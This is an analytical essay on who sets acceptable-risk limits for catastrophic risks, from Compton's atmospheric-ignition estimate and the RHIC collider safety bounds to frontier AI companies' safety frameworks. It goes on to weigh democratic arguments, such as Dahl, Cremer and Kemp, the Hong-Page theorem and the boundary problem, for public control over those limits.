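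The evidence for Compton's limit is poor. It comes from an interview by the novelist Pearl Buck, published in March 1959 in *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, the physicists calculated that the risk was slightly below the limit. But Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. In the surviving technical report, Emil Konopinski and colleagues argue from established physics that a runaway reaction is unreasonable to expect, but they give no probability. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the figure, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

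Kent still thinks that Compton probably said it, because he never corrected Buck's account. That argument is weak, because Compton died only three years after the interview and had already told the story differently in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956). In that version, the bombs must never be made unless his colleagues firmly concluded that they could not explode the air or the sea. The evidence is too weak to treat three in a million as a rule that anyone applied, but a few scientists clearly did consider the question in secret, in wartime, on behalf of everyone alive.

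By 1999 the public could at least read about such risks in the newspapers. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two teams also calculated upper bounds on the risk using evidence from nature, such as the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

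Arnon Dar and colleagues put the risk over RHIC's planned ten years of operation below 2 in 100 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Wit Busza and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that even a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent replied that these bounds were far too high to be reassuring. With six billion people alive, a risk at Dar's bound would mean an expected 120 deaths. The bound is only an upper limit, and the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who considers the bound sufficient on its own must be willing to run the experiment even if the risk is that high. Kent thought RHIC would clearly not have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

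To find an acceptable level, Kent started from an existing policy. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of radioactive waste sites to keep reducing risks until they were below 1 in a million a year. The accidents it had in mind would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as a representative figure. If killing six billion people is at least as bad, per death, as killing five, a consistent limit on the risk of extinction is at most

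10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or one in a million billion. Dar's bound comes to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times higher.

That limit gives no weight to future generations. Kent then supposed that ten billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. Extinction would then prevent 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number of people alive at any one time, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

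Most surveys on catastrophe aversion are evidence against the assumption about large death tolls, but the assumption makes little difference here. With Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84, the limit would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, still about 80,000 times lower than Dar's bound.

A better objection, which Kent partly concedes, is that the calculation ignores the benefits of the experiment. A laboratory could argue that new knowledge is worth a small risk of extinction, but Brookhaven had instead told the public that the risk was negligible. Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent rejected this reasoning because the fact that everyone will eventually die of natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed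 10,000 people a year without their consent.

Kent did not expect everyone to agree on 10⁻¹⁵, or on any other number. His main complaint was about procedure. The managers of a facility choose which scientists to consult, and those scientists apply their own standards of acceptable risk, which may differ from those of the public or of professional risk analysts. Busza's team withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them, and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven neither sought fresh authorisation nor told the press that the case had changed. (RHIC started up in 2000 and destroyed nothing.)

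He wanted people, including experts with no stake in the outcome, to debate limits and, where possible, agree on them before anyone proposed a particular experiment. He thought policy should follow the majority view on how much future lives should count, and pointed out that nobody knew what that view was.

### AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems write their own risk criteria. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many of them promised to publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks, and twelve have done so. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which require the company to add safeguards if a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not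 exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Capability thresholds include no such probability, so it is hard to tell how much risk the company has accepted.

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100 per cent, if it met the highest standard. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of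 its peers on every criterion would score 54.

Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent for saying it drew on relevant research and information shared in industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public.

No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By contrast, the ONR's target for accidents that kill 100 or more people specifies how often they may happen. xAI's threshold alone doesn't show whether the company would release a model that had a 1 per cent chance of causing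 harm on that scale.

Some companies let their competitors influence the limit. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already built equally dangerous systems without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If every company reasoned like this, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

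These scores have limits. The researchers judged what companies had written, so a firm that consulted people privately would get no credit. The weights on the 65 criteria are SaferAI's value judgements. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic also replaced its policy in February 2026. But the finding on public input is more reliable than the ranking, because it mostly requires checking whether a framework mentions the subject.

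Experts on AI policy do not think that companies should set the limits alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to take part in a survey in the autumn of 2024, and 166 did. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
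| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. When the experts rated who should have input, academic and research institutions scored highest at 1.43, AI companies scored 1.12, the people most affected by the risks scored 1.04, and the general public scored lowest at 0.66. Some respondents doubted that the public knew enough about the technology to contribute much. The experts were neutral, at −0.02, on basing limits on the risks that people accept in everyday life, which is close to how British officials set their own limits.

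The survey's respondents were specialists, nearly half of them in the United States or Britain, so their answers don't show what the public thinks about its own role. Schuett and colleagues also ran an open online consultation alongside the survey, which drew 45 participants.

Governments have begun to require frameworks, but they have mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that signs the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, justify them, and not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable, but it sets that threshold itself. It must also state whether and how input from outside actors, such as governments, affects its decision to proceed, which it could apparently do by stating that there is none. Stelling and colleagues note that providers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.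 They also describe a Californian law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish a framework. The law provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework has less to violate.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

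In December the companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines requires a company to state how much risk it will accept or to consult anyone outside the company about it.

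### How the cases compare

| Case | Who chose | Authority | Did they ask the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US discount rate | White House budget office | Statute and presidential orders | Comment period in 2023, none in 2025 |
| US value of a statistical life | Each department | Powers delegated to the department | Rarely |
| UK nuclear limits | Safety regulator | Safety legislation | Comments, after a public inquiry |
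| Igniting the atmosphere | Compton and a few colleagues | Wartime project | No |
| Heavy-ion collider | Physicists whom the laboratory consulted | Laboratory management and federal approval | No |
| Frontier AI | Developers | Their own, with some legal duties to publish | Almost never |

Even the two comment periods were a limited way of asking the public. Anyone could write in, but those who answer notices about discount rates or reactor safety tend to be economists, companies and campaigners, and officials did not have to follow what they said. Neither the White House nor the British regulator consulted a representative sample of the people whose lives its number would be used to value.

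## Arguments for and against letting the public decide

Hardly any of the people who set these limits and weights asked a representative sample of the public about them. Whether they should have depends on what public control is for. Some of its defenders think people have a right to govern themselves, and that scientists infringe this right when they build their own values into their advice. Others expect public control to produce better results, because large and varied groups judge well or because voters stop governments from doing terrible things.

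### The right to a say

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote a short book about who should control nuclear weapons, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, and adapted it for a lecture in Chile. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, contrasts democracy with guardianship, the rule of a small group who supposedly have the knowledge and virtue that ordinary people lack. Plato's philosopher-kings are the classic example, and Lenin's vanguard party is a modern one. Set out as premises, Dahl's case for democracy is roughly this:

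1. Deciding whether to run a catastrophic risk takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge.
2. Technical skill gives nobody special authority in moral questions.
3. The people who would bear the risk have an equal claim to judge what is worth risking.

It follows that these people are entitled to a say in the decision.

Dahl supports the premise about moral judgement with two questions from a 1983 pastoral letter by American Catholic bishops: whether a government may threaten a nuclear war that it would be wrong to fight, and whether it should fire back after its own cities have been destroyed. An engineer may know how many warheads would get through, but that doesn't settle whether to launch them at people who had no part in the attack.

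Dahl also describes a choice between two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, nearly every American dies. The other is more likely to fail, but a failure kills only about a quarter of the population. If the chances of failure are 10 and 40 per cent, the expected number of deaths is about the same, and the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose nearly everyone than to lose a quarter. He holds that expertise cannot settle this question.

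Shaveko questions universal suffrage in *The democracy and substantive justice*, arguing that governing takes virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of than others. Some people probably are better moral judges than others, but they are hard to identify. Dahl observes that no regime has found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians, or to remove the ones who fail. The problem is worse for value weights, because testing whether an economist or a bishop is the better judge of how much unborn people count would require already knowing how much they count.

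Dahl's argument against guardianship still allows delegation, in which citizens lend authority to officials and can take it back. Guardians would keep their authority permanently, and only a revolution could remove them. Because citizens can delegate decisions, self-government doesn't require a referendum on every discount rate. A nuclear regulator that publishes its limits and answers to elected politicians can claim delegated authority. Compton's group could hardly claim it for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because the public didn't know about the risk and so couldn't withdraw permission to take it.

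Having a say also does not mean having a veto, because nobody could open a reactor or an airport if each person at risk could block it. A national vote gives a say only to that country's nationals, which is why *The arsenal and the ballot box* concludes that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically.

### Value judgements inside science

Scientists usually have to answer questions such as whether an outbreak is dangerous before the evidence is complete, and they may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Philosophers call this inductive risk. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be. This applies even to questions that look purely scientific, where delegating to experts seems easiest to defend.

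Let *p* be the probability that a new virus is severe, *M* the harm of ignoring a severe virus, and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Sounding the alarm has the lower expected harm if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means that

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed pandemic is nine times as bad as a false alarm, scientists should sound the alarm once the probability passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Two virologists who agree about all the data can therefore give opposite advice if they weigh the two errors differently. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived this argument in 2000, accepts that values may help to set the threshold, but not that they are a reason to believe the virus is severe.

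The case for democratising science starts from here:

1. Scientists cannot advise a government without deciding how much evidence is enough.
2. That decision depends on value judgements.
3. The advice shapes policies that bind the public.

On this argument, scientists should make these judgements using the public's values rather than their own. Andrew Schroeder proposes that they use the informed values that most people hold. He thinks scientists can often find these values in existing data. Zeynep Pamuk proposes science courts, in which experts argue opposing sides before a representative jury of citizens, who then deliberate and decide.

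Cairns (2025), in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*, sees difficulties with both majority rule and deliberation. A rough majority rule can ignore minorities. Deliberation can reproduce existing inequalities of power, for example when delegates from a poor country hesitate to contradict a creditor. Scientists also make value judgements at every stage of their work, and they would have little time left for research if they had to consult the public about each one.

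Cairns proposes democratising only some of the judgements, and he illustrates this with the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) knew that the virus was new and spread easily, but not how severe it was. Its 2003 guidelines had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May 2009 it dropped those words, and in June it declared a pandemic, which signalled governments to activate their response plans. The virus turned out to be mild overall. The Council of Europe later accused the WHO of changing the definition, and the WHO replied that it had changed only a description. The WHO's director-general had declared the pandemic with advice from a committee of 15 experts, who met in private.

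In Cairns's view, the WHO faced two separate questions. It had to decide whether to accept the inductive risk of acting before it knew how severe the virus was, and it had to decide what should count as a pandemic. He uses the term "ontic risk" for the danger of defining such a category badly. A strict definition may delay the response to a deadly virus, while a loose one may trigger expensive responses to mild ones. More data about swine flu could not have shown which definition was better.

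He compares this to the law. Elected legislators define slander, and a jury decides whether the evidence against a particular defendant is strong enough. Jurors don't consult public opinion, and a trial would be unfair if they did. The public still has some control over verdicts, because jurors may not convict someone whose conduct falls outside the legal definition. In the same way, public values could determine the definition of a pandemic, and scientists could then judge whether an outbreak meets it. This would take far less consultation than asking the public each time scientists apply the definition, because definitions change much less often.

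The proposal is sensible, but the comparison leaves out that jurors don't choose the standard of proof freely. The law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials, and citizens can debate that standard as they can the definition of slander. For catastrophic risks, the standard may matter more than the definition. Suppose that a parliament bans any experiment with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people. Scientists put the risk of a new experiment at one in ten million, but they cannot exclude one in ten thousand. Whether the ban applies depends on how sure they have to be about the risk. If scientists alone decide that, they can undo much of what the parliament decided. The public would therefore also need to set the general standard of evidence, which scientists could then apply case by case.

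### Cremer and Kemp's critique

The term "existential risk" raises the same problem as "pandemic". In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that researchers have built contested values into the definition. Both worked in the field they were criticising, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They published a revised version of the paper as a book chapter in 2024.

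Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, and transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for people to develop into technologically enhanced beings. All three appear in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He identified that potential with technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under these definitions, if people lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technical progress, that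 would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Later definitions seem more neutral. Toby Ord's refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential without specifying what that potential is. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. For example, a long pause in technological development threatens it if we are meant to overcome our biological limits, but may otherwise protect it. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can see its values and reject them.

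Their remedy is to separate four fields of study:

| Field | Subject |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Whether human extinction would be bad, and why |
| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future |
| Catastrophic risk | What causes global catastrophes, and how probable they are |
| Extinction risk | What makes human extinction more or less probable |

This would prevent some confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century as a chance of extinction, although it also covers outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent dystopia. Researchers can define a catastrophe without taking a position on enhanced humans, as Shulman and Thornley do with their threshold of five billion deaths. But someone still has to choose five billion over a lower figure, such as the tenth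 of humanity that some writers use. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective.

They also criticise the field's methods. They argue that researchers look for a single hazard that could kill everyone and neglect how disasters spread through fragile societies. In their view, researchers also multiply very uncertain probabilities by enormous values and treat technological progress as unstoppable, although a 1976 treaty seems to have curbed research on weather warfare.

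Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the techno-utopian approach is unrepresentative is weaker than their critique of the definitions. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians, and a 2007 survey in which 90 per cent of the responding members of a transhumanist association were men. Neither measures what the public thinks, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises. Their guess that few people hold all three views is still plausible.

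They want researchers with more varied values to join the field, and they want deliberative assemblies to consider its policy recommendations, which would then need approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens. Some members of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of this research, replied that independent central banks appear to do better than elected politicians would. They predicted that a global citizens' assembly would cut spending on AI safety and on reducing the risks from engineered viruses and nuclear war. One critic, who otherwise defended the paper, thought that deciding by consensus would rule out bets on neglected causes, where most projects fail and a few succeed spectacularly.

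The prediction about spending may be right, but it counts against letting the public decide only if present spending is right, which is part of what Cremer and Kemp dispute. The point about neglected causes is stronger. A foundation that pays for unpopular research doesn't impose a policy on anyone, and a society in which every grant needed majority approval would discover less. Cremer and Kemp answer that these scholars also seek political influence, and note that the scholars' ideas have reached the UN secretary-general and a British prime minister. But the ideas of many economists and campaigners have reached such leaders too, and nobody asks them to get public approval before giving advice. The demand for public approval is more reasonable when it applies to the government that acts on the advice.

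### Whether diverse groups judge better

Cremer and Kemp also argue that democracy would improve decisions:

1. A diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a less diverse group of more able ones.
2. Democracies bring more diverse minds to a problem than small groups of experts do.

One argument for letting the public decide is that democracies should make fewer mistakes in the long run. The argument draws on a theorem about groups that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to argue that inclusive democracies can be expected to choose better than even a wise few.

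Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists the conditions that the theorem needs. All the solvers score solutions the same way, no two solutions tie, and one is best. No solver ever makes a solution worse. Each solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point, but at least one solver can improve any solution short of the best. Group members take turns until none can improve the result. One solver is the best on average, and unlimited copies of every solver are available. Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals with probability one.

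One of Romaniega's examples shows how this works. The solvers' names are added here:

| Starting solution | Value | Ana's result | Ben's result | Cleo's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.25 | W → X | stuck | W → X |
| X | 0.50 | stuck | X → Y | stuck |
| Y | 0.75 | Y → Z | stuck | stuck |
| Z | 1.00 | finished | finished | finished |

If every starting point is equally likely, Ana averages 0.75, and Ben and Cleo average about 0.69 each. The group of "best individuals" therefore consists entirely of copies of Ana. They all get stuck at X, so a hundred do no better than one. But Ben can move from X to Y, and Ana can then move from Y to Z, so any group that includes them both always finds the best solution.

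Romaniega mainly objects that the theorem's conclusion is almost contained in its assumptions. If somebody can always improve the solution and nobody ever makes it worse, a large enough group must succeed. Such a group would always reach the right answer unanimously, which no real parliament does. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, an earlier critic, wrote that the theorem "has no mathematical interest and little content".

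Romaniega overstates one point by claiming that a group without Ana could not outperform her in this example. Ben and Cleo together get from W to Y and average 0.81, which is higher than any number of copies of Ana would average. Different skills can compensate for lower ability. But the theorem does not establish that they usually do, and it compares the diverse group with copies of one person, which is not a fair model of a committee of experts.

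Thompson also found that the original theorem was false, because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties. If X and Y are equally good, one solver may move the group from X to Y and another may move it back, so the group never reaches Z.

A similar failure occurs when people disagree about values. Of the two treaties discussed earlier, A reduces the chance of a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and B reduces the chance of a war that kills everyone. Someone who counts only living people will see a change from B to A as an improvement, while someone who counts all future generations will want to change it back, and the two could go on for ever. The theorem assumes a shared scale of value, so it cannot support letting the public choose the scale. It does offer some support for consulting a wider range of people about facts, such as how an evacuation might fail.

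### Voters as a safeguard

Cremer and Kemp's remaining argument is that public control prevents disasters that the fight against existential risk might itself cause:

1. Fear of extinction can be used to justify extreme sacrifices and emergency powers.
2. Voters would suffer the consequences, so they would refuse.

Requiring public approval would therefore block the worst policies. Cremer and Kemp fear that an autocrat could use researchers' reasoning to justify such policies. Bostrom, for example, has argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. In another paper, he considers how to protect a world in which some new invention would destroy civilisation by default, and describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones and officials watch for dangerous behaviour. Cremer and Kemp don't accuse researchers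 of wanting to sacrifice a billion people or build a police state.

They cite research that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, as evidence that voters do restrain governments. Famine is an unusually favourable case because its victims are visible, many of them vote, and a government can see the crisis coming and be punished for ignoring it. A policy that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction has no visible victims until it is too late.

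They also cite studies finding that democracy, and women's suffrage in particular, makes war less likely. The best-supported finding in this literature is that democracies rarely fight each other. It is much less clear whether democracies are more peaceful towards other states, and the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war was a democracy.

There is evidence that people who deliberate about climate change in citizens' assemblies often become more willing to act. For example, members of the French climate convention, who were chosen by lot, proposed changes across the economy and a law against ecocide. This suggests that ordinary people will accept demanding policies when they have time to study a problem. The evidence does not test whether an assembly would stop a government from seizing too much power, and an advisory assembly could not do so anyway.

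Cremer and Kemp's own examples of emergency powers also weaken their argument. The Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention in the United States 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, passed an elected Congress by large majorities. Cremer and Kemp could reply that frightened legislators are a poor substitute for citizens who deliberate. But in that case the evidence on famine and war, which comes from ordinary elected governments, is of little use in judging the assemblies they propose.

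Even if the public reliably blocks dangerous policies, it also blocks good ones. Cremer and Kemp cite complaints that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops as a sign that the public takes risk seriously. If the complaints are justified, this caution has kept coal plants open and kept harvests smaller than they could have been.

### When the public is mistaken

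The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to overestimate vivid risks such as tornadoes and underestimate dull ones such as diabetes. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of American adults thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of scientists.

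Shared errors are particularly harmful in a vote. If 101 people vote independently on a question of fact and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

Sunstein would give experts who use cost-benefit analysis a large role in regulating risk. Their analysis would still reflect the public's mistakes about risk, because the biases behind those mistakes also affect people's willingness to pay, which the analysis uses to value benefits.

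More thinking may not remove the biases either. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of invented results to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped a great deal if the correct answer suited the person's politics and very little if it did not. *The ‘Better Argument’ in Legitimate Risk Governance* defends deliberation as a way to reduce distorted perceptions of risk. Kahan's participants did not have to answer anyone who disagreed with them, so his experiment doesn't refute this, but it is a reason to doubt that giving citizens a briefing pack would be enough.

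The best response is to have experts supply the probabilities and ask the public only for the weights. Citizens can decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a pandemic without estimating the chance of one. The division won't be perfect, since people who dislike a policy tend to doubt the facts in its favour, and some answers about weights will rest on factual mistakes. But it would still keep most of the errors that worry Sunstein out of the calculation.

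Letting the public decide would not prevent terrible policy if the public's values were terrible. In a 2017 experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. The safeguard Cremer and Kemp describe depends on voters' fear for themselves, so it gives little protection to foreigners or to an unpopular minority at home. Most democracies address this problem with rights that an ordinary majority cannot remove. A public that chose value weights would need similar limits, such as a rule that nobody's life counts for less because of race or religion. Experts would need the same limits, since they can accept grave wrongs too.

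### Urgency and secrecy

Some decisions leave no time for a vote. A president warned of a nuclear attack has minutes to respond, and governments keep many of the relevant facts secret. Dahl recognised the problem long before his book on guardianship. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes a 1953 essay in which he called it "scarcely debatable" that democratic politics was working badly for atomic energy.

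The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues on principle that starting a nuclear war is probably the most consequential decision a state can make, so people who care about democracy cannot make it the one exception to popular rule. That principle doesn't give the president any more time to decide, but a more practical answer is that the public can settle the values before the emergency. Voters have years to debate whether their country should ever use nuclear weapons first or aim them at cities, even though they cannot debate a launch order. Similarly, the WHO could have settled what counts as a pandemic well before 2009. The assembly of its 194 member states met in May that year, a month before the WHO declared a pandemic, but on pandemics it discussed only the sharing of virus samples and access to vaccines and other benefits.

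Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because a public debate about engineered viruses should not include instructions for making one. But people can decide how much risk to accept from such research without those instructions. Secrecy also hides mistakes and abuses. The Loop notes that secrecy helped France expose thousands of civilians in Polynesia to radioactive contamination from its nuclear tests. Rules set in advance won't cover every surprise, so someone will still need emergency authority. A legislature can limit how long that authority lasts and require an account of its use afterwards.

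### Unpopular views that may be right

A moral view can be unpopular and correct. In many societies, the first people to call for the abolition of slavery were a small minority. Cremer and Kemp concede that being unrepresentative is not evidence that the techno-utopian approach is wrong. They object that relying on one unrepresentative view is risky when nobody can be sure which view is right.

A committed longtermist might answer that delay is risky too, because if extinction would prevent trillions of lives, waiting for the public to agree could be the worst mistake in history. But other confident minorities can reason in the same way, including people who believe human extinction would be good because it would end suffering. A rule that let longtermists override the public because they were convinced would let these people do so too. Even if longtermists are right, that alone would not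 entitle them to set the weights for everyone else, though it would give them a strong reason to publish, campaign and stand for election, and give legislators a reason to hear them out.

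## Who counts as the public

People who want the public to set the weights usually mean the living adult citizens of one country. That definition needs a defence when a harm crosses borders and lasts for centuries, because it leaves out most of the people at risk.

### A vote on who may vote

Political philosophers call the question of who should have a say in a democratic decision the boundary problem. If a country wants to vote on whether sixteen-year-olds should have a say in its nuclear policy, someone must first decide whether sixteen-year-olds can take part in that vote. A preliminary vote would raise the same question, and so on without end. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) distinguish this regress from two other problems: the concept of democracy doesn't determine who belongs to the people, and neither do the reasons for caring about democracy. They argue that all three can be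 solved. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, remarks that every notion of democracy refers to a people who govern themselves, but that the classic treatises say little about who belongs to that people.

In practice, the people already included decide who else counts as the public. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) gives the example of American women, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. People who will be born in 2090 can't march or petition to be included, as those women could.

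If a vote can't settle who counts as the public, a principle has to. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, names two leading candidates. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only those affected by a decision, and the all-subjected principle gives one to all and only those subject to it.

### Closing off the North Sea

*Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (Doorn, 2025) describes an extreme remedy for rising seas in northern Europe, which the oceanographers Sjoerd Groeskamp and Joakim Kjellsson assessed in 2020. One dam would run from France to the south-western tip of England and another from north-eastern Scotland to Norway, turning the North Sea into a lake that would slowly become fresh. The dams would protect more than 25 million people. The oceanographers estimate that doing nothing would cost five to ten times as much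 as protecting the coasts or moving people away from them. Their figures leave out damage to marine life and livelihoods, and possible changes in winds and rainfall.

Under the all-affected principle, the people on the threatened coasts, the taxpayers who would fund the dams, and the crews who fish there should all have a say. So should farmers far away if the rain shifts, and people living behind the dams in 2300, who will have to maintain them or risk a flood.

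But who is affected depends on which option wins. If governments raise the existing sea walls instead, the distant farmers won't be affected. Since nobody knows the result in advance, a fair vote would have to include everyone whom any option might affect, and for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that is everybody. The principle also seems to give a farmer who might lose a little rain the same say as a family that might lose its house. Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes would fix this, but someone would first have to choose a common scale for measuring the stakes, and that is one of the choices the public was supposed to make.

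The all-subjected principle includes fewer people. They might count as subject to a decision if it legally binds them or if it coerces them, and *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* argues that the principle picks out the wrong people on both readings. A treaty to build the dams would bind the citizens of the countries that signed it, and perhaps foreign crews whom it barred from the enclosed water. It would not bind or coerce the distant farmer, who would get no say even if he lost his livelihood. People alive in 2300 would be subject to the treaty if it were still in force and could repeal it, but they could not easily turn the lake back into a sea. The principle seems to give them no say over that change.

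In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Song rejects both principles and argues that the boundaries of the state should define the people, because the newer approaches pay too little attention to the conditions that democracy needs. An electorate that changed with every decision would have no settled way to raise taxes, enforce its choices or remove the people who made them. The best answer is probably to separate who decides from who may complain. States should decide, because they can act and answer for what they do, but the all-affected principle is still the better guide to who may complain about their decisions.

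### Marglin's axiom

In a 1963 argument about the discount rate, the economist Stephen Marglin considered it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of people who are "presently members of the body politic", which excludes future generations. He was arguing against the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, whose position Robinson (1990) sets out in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Pigou thought that people's preference for present pleasures was irrational, and that government was "the trustee for unborn generations" as well as for living citizens. Marglin called this view authoritarian, and an economist who overrules voters' impatience on behalf of the unborn does look rather like one of Dahl's guardians.

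One reply is that citizens have moral views about future people, and a government that reflects its citizens will reflect those views too. Marglin accepted much of this. He and the economist Otto Eckstein argued that people want different things collectively than they want privately, and would choose a lower discount rate for public projects than their market choices imply. For example, a man who saves nothing himself may still vote for a flood barrier that will protect his great-grandchildren, if his neighbours have to pay for it too. Marglin and Eckstein therefore wanted to set the rate from political processes as well as market prices.

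On this reply, future people get whatever living people are inclined to give them, and living people are more inclined to give to their own group. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two preregistered experiments in which people chose between a selfish option and one that was better for those who came later. One experiment, with 1,393 participants, used arbitrary groups, and the other, with 1,781, used Japan and China. In both, people were more willing to sacrifice when future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfish when outsiders would. A Nigerian child born in 2090 would be at a disadvantage with American voters both for not being alive yet and for being foreign.

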